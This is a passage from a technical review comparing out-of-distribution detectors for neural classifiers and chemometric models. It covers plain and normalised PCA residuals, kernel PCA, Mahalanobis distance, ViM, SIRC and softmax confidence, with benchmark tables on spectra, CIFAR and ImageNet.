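| Softmax confidence, tuned | 0 of 61 | 3 of 5 |
| Energy, tuned | 0 of 61 | 3 of 5 |
| DIME, tuned | 1 of 61 | 5 of 5 |

In the code, Mahynski calls DIME's result perfect, although DIME rejected one known spectrum. The classifier correctly labelled every known spectrum that the detector accepted. With tuned limits, softmax confidence and energy accepted the same two novel spectra. Both came from one material, which the network classified as one of its known classes.

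A residual should help in a case like this. The network has 1,024 features and only ten logits, so at least 1,014 directions in feature space have no effect on softmax confidence or energy. DIME's subspace had 20 directions, which left the residual sensitive to the other 1,004. Networks discard whatever does not separate their training classes, but this may be less of a problem here because training on the ten materials never changed the features.

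Five novel spectra are too few to settle the matter. A detector that rejects 55% of novel spectra would reject all five about one time in 20. DIME's advantage over the tuned softmax detector also rests on two spectra of one material, which is little more than a single case. The tuning was what chemometricians call compliant, because Mahynski chose the settings using fewer than 20 other spectra of the same three materials. Spectra of a truly unknown material would not be available for tuning.

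The order of detector and classifier does not by itself solve the problem of inputs that fall between classes. Mahynski shows this with the iris data, again leaving versicolor out of training. The detector that rejected 37 of 40 versicolor flowers was an isolation forest, which flags points that random splits of the data separate quickly and makes no assumption about the shape of the known data. Mahynski also used two petal measurements to fit a single ellipse around setosa and virginica. Versicolor lies between these species, and the ellipse rejected only 2 of the 40 versicolor flowers, along with 12 of the 40 virginica. A global subspace such as DIME's can fail in a similar way.

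A detector placed in front of a classifier can also duplicate what the classifier already does. One of Mahynski's classifiers, a form of PLS, could reject unfamiliar samples itself, and on its own it rejected 38 of the 40 versicolor flowers and 7 of the 80 known ones. Adding the isolation forest raised those numbers to 39 and 15.

### SIMCA itself against a neural network

All of these experiments use a residual inside a network. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of SIMCA and a neural network with a softmax threshold on the same spectra, with the same classes withheld. The closest study is an earlier one from NIST on gamma-ray spectra. Ecosyste.ms' *Classification and Authentication of Materials using Prompt Gamma Ray Activation Analysis*, a page about the study's code, describes a comparison of ordinary classifiers with class models, including DD-SIMCA. Random forests, which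 combine the votes of many decision trees, did best when the list of materials was complete. The class models came close, and with suitable preprocessing all the models were nearly perfect. If SIMCA can do that well on the original spectra, a neural network has little room to improve on it, at least for materials as distinct as these.

SIMCA did worse than a random forest in one of Mahynski's iris examples. Placed after an isolation forest, DD-SIMCA accepted 30 of 40 setosa flowers, while a random forest in the same position accepted 36. Neither combination classified any flower of the other two species as setosa. The dataset was small, the models had trained on most of it, and the random forest had the advantage of learning from virginica as a contrasting class.

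Recent work with neural networks on chemical measurements suggests that softmax confidence alone is not enough to detect unknown chemicals. In *Standoff chemical identification of harmful aerosols*, Mathews, Lalko and colleagues (2026) identified airborne particles from the infrared light the particles absorb and scatter. Their network starts with a 51-component PCA layer and chooses among about 100 chemicals. It gave benzyl fentanyl, which they tested in place of fentanyl, a softmax probability above 0.99. They still added a separate anomaly filter after the classifier to keep the system from assigning unknown chemicals to known classes.

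In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) identified five root pathogens growing on germinating acorns with an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors that respond differently to different smells. Theirs had 14 sensor channels. When they withheld classes from training, softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 57%. A distance measured in the network's features scored 97%. OpenMax, which estimates the probability of an unknown class from the distance between an input's activations and the class means, scored 93%.

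The feature distance compares an input with the centres of the known classes, so it is related to SIMCA's residual but is not the same measure. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences were not statistically significant. The 330 readings for each class came from 15 jars, about 22 from each, so the data contain far fewer independent samples than readings. On a second gas-sensor dataset, a combination of several classifiers had a higher average AUROC than the feature distance.

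## Why does the plain residual fall below softmax on larger tests, and what repairs it?

Later tests reversed the small lead that the residual had in the first comparisons. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared softmax confidence with a plain residual, which uses one flat subspace for the features of all known classes:

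| Known data and network | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | Softmax confidence | 90.6% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | Plain residual | 74.8% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Plain residual | 57.4% | 84.4% |

For CIFAR-10, the novel images were textures and four sets of scenes: Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, one cropped and one shrunk to fit the network. For ImageNet, they were species from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures.

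The residual narrowly beat softmax confidence on the cropped LSUN scenes, with an AUROC of 96.3% against 95.7%, but scored only 66.3% on the shrunken ones. With ImageNet as the known data, it scored 87.8% on textures but only about 45% on both sets of scenes, so a random ImageNet photograph had a larger residual than a random scene more than half the time.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Shen and colleagues ran PCA themselves but took the softmax result for CIFAR-10 from an earlier paper. On ImageNet, two other groups report a softmax AUROC of 82.0% with the same architecture and the same four novel datasets. Using that figure would widen the gap from 19 points to about 25.

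### Long feature vectors have long residuals

One of those groups, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the failure to the length of the feature vectors. If $\mu$ is the mean of the training features and $\theta(x)$ is the angle between $h(x)-\mu$ and the principal subspace, the residual is

$$e(x) = \lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert \,\sin\theta(x)$$

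In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the angle was usually larger for novel images, as expected. But known images usually had longer centred vectors, and the two differences largely cancelled. Suppose a known image has a centred vector of length 20 at 40° to the subspace, and a novel image has one of length 18 at 45°. The residuals are 12.9 and 12.7, so the novel image looks slightly more familiar despite its larger angle.

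Guan and colleagues estimated the average squared length for each dataset by fitting a skewed distribution to each feature. They used a low estimate for the known images and high estimates for the novel ones, so that the comparison would count against their explanation:

| Images | Average squared length | AUROC of the plain residual |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (known) | At least 393 | |
| Textures | At most 388 | 87.8% |
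| iNaturalist | At most 370 | 52.0% |
| SUN | At most 335 | 44.8% |
| Places | At most 334 | 45.2% |

The residual worked best on the novel images whose vectors were nearly as long as those of known images. This is what the explanation predicts, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the angles also differ between them. Guan and colleagues do not explain why the features of known images vary more.

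Their repair divides the residual by the length of the feature vector:

$$r(x) = \frac{e(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

On its own, this relative residual still separated known and novel images only weakly. Guan and colleagues therefore multiplied $1-r(x)$ by an existing score that is high for known inputs, such as softmax confidence. If two images both have a confidence of 0.95, one with a relative residual of 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.76, and one with a relative residual of 0.6 gets 0.38.

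The combination improved all the scores they tried on ImageNet with ResNet-50. ReAct in the table is a method that caps unusually large features before computing the energy score:

| Existing score | AUROC alone | AUROC combined | FPR95 alone | FPR95 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 82.0% | 84.6% | 67.0% | 62.7% |
| Energy | 86.2% | 88.8% | 58.4% | 49.5% |
| ReAct | 93.0% | 95.8% | 31.4% | 18.7% |

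Much of the gain came from textures, which the plain residual already detected fairly well. Combining the relative residual with energy lowered FPR95 from 53.7% to 29.3% on textures, but only from 64.9% to 64.1% on Places. Guan and colleagues report in their supplement that, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, combining it with ReAct lowered FPR95 from 43.1% to 24.8% on house numbers but raised it from 70.8% to 79.8% on Places365.

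### Normalising before fitting the subspace

A more thorough repair is to divide every feature vector by its length before running PCA, so that only its direction counts. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this step separately from the rest of their method. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Novel images | Softmax | Plain residual | Normalised residual | Normalised, with Gaussian kernel |
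|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 87.7% | 52.0% | 83.4% | 89.3% |
| SUN | 80.9% | 44.9% | 79.9% | 83.7% |
| Places | 79.8% | 45.2% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Textures | 79.6% | 87.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Average | 82.0% | 57.5% | 83.9% | 87.5% |

Normalisation alone raised the average by 26 points, which is strong evidence that differences in length caused most of the failure in this network. In Shen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, normalisation raised AUROC from 74.8% to 91.3%, just above softmax confidence at 90.6%.

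However, the normalised residual's lead on ImageNet comes entirely from textures. It does worse than softmax confidence on each of the other three datasets, where it averages 79.1% against 82.8%. Softmax confidence would still be the better choice for detecting unfamiliar species or scenes.

Normalising first also changes the centring. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, points out that PCA subtracts the mean of the known features from every input. If novel features have a different typical length, their mean lies elsewhere, and subtracting the known mean shifts them misleadingly. A vector and a copy half as long have the same direction but end up in different places after this subtraction. Guan and colleagues divide only after subtracting the mean, so their method does not prevent this.

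The two repairs may differ little in practice. When Fang and colleagues multiplied softmax confidence by each version of the residual, the AUROC was 84.6% with the relative residual and 84.8% with the normalised one. With energy in place of softmax confidence, the figures were 88.8% and 89.4%. Normalisation also removes useful information about feature length, since known images tend to have longer vectors in this network. That may be one reason these combinations beat the normalised residual alone. Longer features tend to produce larger logits, so the energy score can retain some of the information that normalisation removes.

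### Curved surfaces

A flat subspace describes features badly if they lie on a curved surface. Suppose the known features form a circle in a plane. PCA needs both dimensions of the plane to describe the circle, so a novel input at the circle's centre has a residual of zero.

Kernel PCA can follow such a curve. Fang and colleagues measure the similarity of two normalised feature vectors $a$ and $b$ with a Gaussian kernel:

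$$k(a,b) = e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Running PCA on these similarities amounts to fitting a flat subspace in a much larger space, which can correspond to a curved surface in the original feature space.

A direct calculation would compare all 1.28 million ImageNet training images with one another, which would produce a matrix of about 1.6 trillion numbers. Fang and colleagues avoid it by approximating the kernel with random cosine functions. They proceed as follows:

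1. Divide each feature vector by its length.
2. Compute $M$ new features of the form $\cos(\omega_i \cdot z + u_i)$ from the normalised vector $z$, with random $\omega_i$ and $u_i$. For ResNet-50, $M$ is 4,096, twice the number of original features.
3. Run ordinary centred PCA on the new features.
4. Use the residual of a new input as its novelty score.

This takes about 0.09 milliseconds per image and 29 megabytes of storage. A nearest-neighbour detector took about 16 milliseconds on the same machine and stored 20 gigabytes of training features.

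The Gaussian kernel added 3.7 points to the normalised residual's average AUROC and lifted it above softmax confidence on every dataset except Places. Without normalisation, the Gaussian kernel scored 50.6%, which is no better than guessing and worse than the flat subspace. Curvature therefore seems to matter, but much less than length.

The choice of kernel also matters. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with a Laplacian one lowered the average from 87.5% to 80.6%, and a polynomial kernel lowered it to 78.0%. Both did worse than normalisation alone. The Gaussian kernel's width, set by $\gamma$, also needs tuning. If $\gamma$ is very large, every pair of images has a similarity near 0 and PCA finds no structure, and if it is very small, the method becomes almost the same as ordinary PCA. Fang and colleagues list the hand-picked kernels and carefully tuned parameters as a limitation, and a user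 without examples of novel inputs may find it hard to tune them equally well.

As a substitute for the random cosines, the 2025 version compares each input with the training images that score lowest on an energy function of the logits. These images should lie near the edge of the known data, where a uniform sample would leave gaps. Better coverage there should allow a tighter acceptance limit.

### The same repair for Mahalanobis distance

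Feature length can also distort the Mahalanobis distance, which contains a weighted form of the residual. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues measured a Mahalanobis AUROC of 58.5%, almost as low as the plain residual's 57.4%. Normalising the features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 88.1%.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied why the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance was a poor detector in SwinV2-B, an image network. The method assumes that each class follows a normal distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. With about a thousand features, the vectors in a class should then have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein instead found that lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. Images with longer vectors got larger distances, whether they were known or novel.

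Novel images became easier to detect when their feature vectors were stretched and harder to detect when the vectors were shrunk, as expected if length was responsible. Length also explains why the distance sometimes accepts images that should be trivial to reject. A plain black image produces little activity in the network, so its feature vector is short and its distance is small. With three networks, the unnormalised distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 kinds of artificial image, where failure meant accepting at least 10% of the images at the FPR95 threshold. After normalisation, it failed on none with any of the networks.

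Normalisation also spread the false rejections across more classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the rejected 5% came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it.

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, normalising the vectors lowered the Mahalanobis distance's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Softmax confidence averaged 52.7%, so the distance did better on average even without normalisation. Detection got worse on three classifiers, but two of them already had vectors of fairly uniform length, so there was little to correct.

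The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5% for another ResNet-50, trained by a contrastive method that gives images of the same class similar features. Both networks were tested on the same novel images, so whether a network needs the repair can depend on how it was trained. The plain residual may therefore not fail in every ResNet-50 as it did in Shen and colleagues' network.

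### One subspace for many classes

A residual measured from a global subspace can miss inputs that fall between classes, which could be a serious problem with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The evidence is indirect, because neither Shen and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues compared global with per-class subspaces on ImageNet.

The Mahalanobis results suggest that the lack of class centres was not the main cause of the ImageNet failure. The usual Mahalanobis distance is measured from the centre of each class, but it scored only 58.5%, hardly better than the global residual. With normalised features, it scored 88.1% and the flat global residual scored 83.9%. The difference of about four points could come from the class centres or from dividing each direction by its variance.

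On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance scored 92.7%, 18 points above the plain residual, and normalisation raised it to 95.9%. Class centres, variance weights or both can apparently make up for much of the plain residual's weakness when there are only ten classes.

Per-class subspaces also did well on CIFAR-10 in the Intel experiments, with an AUROC of 95.3% on LSUN scenes at the layer nearest the output. Shen and colleagues' global residual scored only 66.3% on shrunken LSUN scenes, but the two results are just roughly comparable because the Intel results depended heavily on the layer. The Intel network also had 512 features at that layer, compared with 128 in the WideResNet, so the WideResNet's residual had fewer directions left to measure.

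Shen and colleagues' own repair still uses one subspace for all known classes. They suggest class-aware residuals as future work.

### Novel images that share the known subspace

Normalisation can't help when the features of a novel image point in the same directions as those of known images. For example, a photograph of a kitchen may show a stove and a frying pan, which are both ImageNet classes. The network is then likely to represent the photograph with familiar features, even though "kitchen" is not one of its classes.

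The repaired detectors still have this weakness. Shen and colleagues count the scenes in SUN and Places as near-OOD, and the species and textures as far-OOD. The normalised Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.8% on the far group but 81.5% on the near group, where it wrongly accepted 71% of the images at the FPR95 threshold. Kernel PCA had similar AUROCs of 93.8% and 81.3%.

Their method, RecOE, changes the features themselves. It builds on outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier on example outliers as well as known images. Ordinary outlier exposure teaches the network to spread its softmax probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. RecOE uses the outliers to fit a second subspace:

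1. Collect example outliers. For ImageNet these came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes.
2. Normalise the features and set up one subspace for known images and another for outliers, with 512 directions each.
3. Fine-tune the network and both subspaces together. The loss rewards small residuals from an image's own subspace and large residuals from the other one, and penalises overlap between the two. The ordinary classification loss stays in place.
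4. Score a new input by the difference between its squared residuals:

$$S(x) = E_{\text{out}}(x) - E_{\text{known}}(x)$$

A low score means that the outlier subspace fits the input relatively well, so the detector rejects the input. The score compares the input's fit to the known data with its fit to the example outliers, rather than measuring only its distance from the known data. This is similar to the ratio of probabilities that Li and colleagues recommend. The quality of the example outliers limits how well the comparison works.

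RecOE reached an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 4.4% on CIFAR-10, and 91.1% and 36.3% on ImageNet. The fair benchmark is ordinary outlier exposure rather than softmax confidence, which does not learn from outliers as RecOE does. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet, so RecOE's advantage over it was small on CIFAR-10 and large on ImageNet.

RecOE helped most on the test sets that normalisation had improved least. On the near group of scenes, its AUROC was 88.5%, seven points above the normalised Mahalanobis distance. On textures it scored only 88.8%, ten points below that distance and barely above the plain residual. ImageNet-21K has many plants, animals and objects but few pictures of bare texture, so the second subspace may fit textures poorly. The many plants and animals may also explain RecOE's low FPR95 on iNaturalist's species, which was 7.9%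 against 50.2% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance.

Most of the improvement seems to come from retraining the network. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and trained only the two subspaces, AUROC on ImageNet fell to 88.2%, the same as the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which needs no outliers. When they retrained the network with only the subspace for known images, AUROC was 90.6%, so the second subspace added just half a point.

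RecOE did less well when the example outliers were more closely related to the known data. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as the outliers, and tested on the usual novel datasets. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 85.8%, against 80.8% for RecOE. RecOE had the better FPR95, 63.6% against 69.2%, so which method is preferable depends on the threshold. This setting is probably closer to many real applications, where the available outliers come from the same source as the known images. Compliant tuning of SIMCA models has the same weakness.

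### Ordinary mistakes

These repairs are all meant to improve detection of novel inputs, and none of them helps the residual catch ordinary misclassifications. An ambiguous picture of a bear can have a small residual even though its softmax confidence is low. Normalising the features or using a curved subspace doesn't change this, because the picture is similar to the training data.

Jaeger and colleagues designed their benchmark, FD-Shifts, to count both kinds of error, and found that softmax confidence did best overall. They object that four separate fields study how to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines. They also consider it unrealistic for most applications to assume that failures come only from new classes, and not from known classes that look different.

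The main measure in FD-Shifts is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of those accepted inputs with wrong labels. A detector that finds every novel input can still do badly if it accepts many misclassified known ones.

Multiplying confidence by a residual term, as Guan and colleagues do, can disturb the order in which softmax confidence ranks ordinary mistakes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed a more cautious combination called SIRC. It pairs softmax confidence $c$ with a score computed from the features, and the residual from ViM is one of the scores they use. If known inputs have residuals with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the rule amounts to rejecting inputs with a high value of

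$$u(x) = (1-c(x))\left(1+e^{(r(x)-m)/s\,-\,3}\right)$$

For an input with an average residual, the exponential is 0.05, so the score is almost the same as one minus the confidence. The exponential reaches 1 when the residual is three standard deviations above average, and grows quickly after that. The residual therefore has little influence until it is clearly abnormal, and ordinary mistakes are ranked roughly as they are by softmax confidence.

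Suppose that known images have relative residuals with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a detector scores four images:

| Image | Label | Confidence | Relative residual | Product $(1-r)c$ | SIRC score $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known | Right | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Unusual known | Right | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguous known | Wrong | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
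| Novel | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

If the detector accepts two of the four images, softmax confidence accepts the novel one, while the residual alone and the product both accept the ambiguous one. SIRC accepts the two images that the classifier labels correctly, so its risk at 50% coverage is zero, compared with 50% for the others.

In ImageNet tests with several convolutional networks, Xia and Bouganis found that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax confidence at detecting misclassified and novel images together, while existing detectors built only for novel inputs did not.

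SIRC has trouble with novel inputs that receive extremely high confidence, because the factor $1-c$ is then close to zero. If the novel image in the table had a confidence of 0.9999, its score would fall to 0.0004 and SIRC would accept it before any of the others. Its residual would have to be about ten standard deviations above average for SIRC to rank it more suspicious than the unusual known image.

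## Does the answer change with large pretrained models?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their features from the same images that defined the known classes. Many engineers now start with a network already trained on a much larger collection and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own classes. Such a network has features for many things outside its final list of classes, and in tests on images these features mostly help residual distances. With fine-tuned vision transformers, residual distances are among the best detectors of novel inputs, but softmax confidence is still better at catching misclassified inputs from the known classes.

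### Twenty-two scores on two kinds of network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier: 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, and 40 vision transformers (ViTs) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. VGG-13 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, while a ViT cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

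They graded the novel datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the known data in the features of CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were near, house numbers and three sets of scenes were mid, and textures and Places365 were far. The main measure averages the rate of accepted errors over all thresholds, counting any accepted novel image as an error. The novelty tests left out known images that the classifier mislabelled, so flagging ordinary mistakes did not improve a score's result.

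The table lists the scores that were most often the best, or statistically tied with the best:

| Inputs to reject | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified known images | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy |
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | Mixed, including PCA reconstruction error, ViM and largest logit |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
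| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Plain residual, ViM, pNML |

Generalised entropy measures how evenly the softmax probability is spread over the classes. CTM is the cosine of the angle between the features and the closest class's weight vector. fDBD measures how far the features are from the classifier's decision boundaries, relative to their distance from the training mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images. pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the last layer were updated with the new input.

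The transformer column contains three versions of the residual. PCA reconstruction error is the relative residual of Guan and colleagues, which divides by the norm of the feature vector. Kernel PCA reconstruction error is the curved version of Fang and colleagues. The plain residual is the one ViM uses, but without the logits. Kernel PCA reconstruction error was among the best on mid inputs for three of the four known datasets. The plain residual did well on far inputs, although it had done much worse than softmax confidence with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

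Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct the lists of winners for the large number of comparisons. With correction, every score in a winning group remained, but the average group grew from 2.8 scores to 5.0. The table is therefore better evidence that the listed scores belong among the winners than that the other scores don't.

### A subspace for the predicted class

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also ran a test that comes close to SIMCA. They fitted a separate PCA to each class's training features and measured a new image's relative residual from the subspace of its predicted class. On VGG-13, this beat the standard version, which appears to use one global subspace, in all 32 comparisons. On transformers, it won 26 of 32. The comparisons are not independent, because each network was tested on several novel datasets, but the VGG-13 result is still hard to attribute to chance.

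Taking the smallest residual over all classes, as SIMCA would, worked almost as well, winning all 32 comparisons on VGG-13 and 25 of 32 on transformers. Measuring from the average of the class reconstructions was much worse than the global version and lost every comparison. That average doesn't belong to any class, so even a typical image from a known class can be far from it.

The per-class version improved on the global version by an average of 38.6 units of the main measure on VGG-13 and 11.6 on transformers. In another of the paper's experiments, the strongest single score was only 2 to 4 units worse than the best choice for each test, so the global version must have been very poor on VGG-13. The per-class version still did not become a leading detector. On VGG-13 it joined the winners in only two more groups, and on transformers it went from one winning group to three, out of 12 combinations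 of known dataset and distance.

With kernel PCA, using the predicted class's own subspace did not significantly improve results on VGG-13, doing better in 38 comparisons and worse in 34. A single curved surface can follow several separate classes, so it may already provide most of the benefit of per-class subspaces.

These tests provide more direct evidence for per-class subspaces than the earlier ImageNet results, which only compared global residuals with Mahalanobis distances. However, these tests still don't include SIMCA's score distance or its acceptance limits.

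### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference between the two kinds of network by neural collapse, a pattern that often appears in the last layer late in training. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out at equal lengths and equal angles, and each class's weight vector turns to point along its mean. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the overall mean, approaches

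$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For three classes this is −1/2, so the means point 120° apart.

They measured eight aspects of collapse on the training data. The clearest difference was in the alignment of weights and means. If $W$ is the matrix of weight vectors, $M$ the matrix of centred class means, and both are scaled to length 1, the measure is

$$\lVert W^\top - M\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector. The measure is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 for none. VGG-13 averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on the four known datasets, which means cosines of 0.94 to 0.98. The transformers averaged between 0.85 and 1.27, or cosines of only 0.37 to 0.57.

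In a strongly collapsed network, the features of a known image point almost exactly along one weight vector, so its CTM score is close to 1. A novel image's features are unlikely to align as closely. Energy and the largest logit also work when novel features have ordinary lengths. But on far inputs, an unusually long feature vector can produce a large logit even if it aligns poorly with the weight vector. CTM does not depend on length, which may be why it outperforms them on these inputs.

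In a fine-tuned transformer, it is harder to infer from the weights where the known features lie, so a score that uses only the weights misses more. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that novel images fall into subspaces left over from pretraining. For example, a network fine-tuned to recognise dogs may still have features for foxes and wolves. A residual would detect these animals more easily if their features point outside the dog subspace, but less easily if fine-tuning has merged the animals into one class.

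They argue that a collapsed network needs only one shared subspace, while a fine-tuned transformer benefits more from class subspaces. This fits their results for some scores, but PCA reconstruction error gained much more from class subspaces on VGG-13 than on the transformer. A simpler explanation may be that a global subspace misses novel images that lie between the classes. If each class shrinks to a point, its model has almost no directions to fit, so the residual becomes the distance from the class mean.

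The evidence linking collapse to the winning scores is correlational. The 22 scores tended to rank in a similar order on networks with similar collapse measurements, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.63 for three ways of training VGG-13 and 0.70 for the transformers. The link remained after allowing for accuracy. Nobody varied the amount of collapse while holding everything else fixed, and the two kinds of network also differ in architecture and pretraining.

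A predictor trained on VGG-13 used the collapse measurements alone to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores for each of 56 ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the shortlist was on average 0.5 to 0.9 units worse than the best of all 22, compared with 2.1 to 3.6 for the strongest single score. But random shortlists of the same length came within about 1.4 units of the best score, so much of the improvement came from picking the best of eight afterwards. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the predictor's shortlists did about as well as random ones. The measurements therefore don't yet help someone choose a detector for a large pretrained network.

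The transformer results may also depend on the known datasets being small. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance on normalised features came first most often, in 34% of the tests. On the smaller datasets, it was rarely among the winners.

### ViM across architectures

ViM, which combines a residual with the energy score, had already done well on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues tested it on six networks against textures, iNaturalist species and two other image collections, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. The average AUROCs were:

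| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax confidence | Plain residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | No | 77.3% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| RepVGG | No | 78.1% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50d | No | 78.0% | 87.0% | 89.2% |
| DeiT | No | 79.5% | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| ViT | Yes | 89.4% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| Swin | Yes | 87.6% | 92.9% | 94.1% |

The plain residual beats softmax confidence in every row, though it failed on ImageNet in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the choice of novel images. With BiT, the residual trailed softmax confidence by 4 points on OpenImage-O and 11 on iNaturalist, but led by 18 on textures and 24 on ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O was deliberately built from images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, which puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage.

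With the pretrained ViT, the residual beat softmax confidence on all four collections, though by only 0.2 points on OpenImage-O. Energy beat the residual on all four, averaging 94.9%. ViM led energy by 1.3 points and Mahalanobis distance by 0.2. So the case for using a residual in this network looks strong against softmax confidence but modest against the best alternatives.

AUROC also doesn't show that, with DeiT, softmax confidence was the best of the three methods for a user who wanted to keep 95% of known images. Its FPR95, the share of unknown images wrongly accepted at that threshold, was 66.4%, compared with 70.0% for ViM and 74.1% for the residual.

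### A cleaner test

Some of these supposedly novel images contain known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 25.6% of those from the original textures collection and 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O. The share was below 5% in both OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist set. Pictures in the textures category "striped", for instance, often show zebras.

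A detector should accept Places images that contain known objects, but the test counts each acceptance as an error. Even a perfect detector that accepted 95% of them would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. The 64% that Guan and colleagues reached there with energy and a relative residual is therefore less bad than it looks.

Contamination can also change the ranking of detectors, because a better network is more likely to recognise a known object in the background. Removing the contaminated images from Places lowered a transformer's FPR95 by 20 points with softmax confidence and 26 points with Mahalanobis distance.

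Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM had been the best method on the older test sets. Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, with an average FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 32.6% for ViM and 51.9% for softmax confidence.

NINCO also helps to separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures with and without ImageNet-21K. The table gives average FPR95:

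| Network | Pretrained | Softmax confidence | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Yes | 51.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | No | 69.5% | 69.4% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT | Yes | 67.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| BiT | No | 78.8% | 73.5% | 83.5% | 64.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 47.2% | 41.5% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 64.7% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
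| SwinV2-B | Yes | 51.1% | 54.8% | 62.8% | 53.8% |
| SwinV2-B | No | 69.9% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

ViM had a large advantage over softmax confidence on the pretrained ViT and on BiT, a pretrained convolutional network, but almost none on the ViT without pretraining. Across all nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, ViM averaged 46.5%, ten points better than softmax confidence. Across the 12 networks without pretraining, it averaged 68.7%, only one point better. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than whether the network is a transformer, although it did not help with SwinV2-B.

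Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an input's squared distance from the overall mean, $\Delta_0^2$, from its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}}^2 = \min_k \Delta_k^2 - \Delta_0^2$$

The subtraction removes whatever makes an input unusual relative to all the training data and leaves what makes it a poor fit to its nearest class. The resulting score beat softmax confidence with 22 of the 26 networks, compared with 17 for ViM. However, the score can be too low for inputs that are far from all the training data. An input with distances of 60 to its nearest class and 40 to the training data as a whole scores 20, while a much stranger one with distances of 500 and 495 scores only 5.

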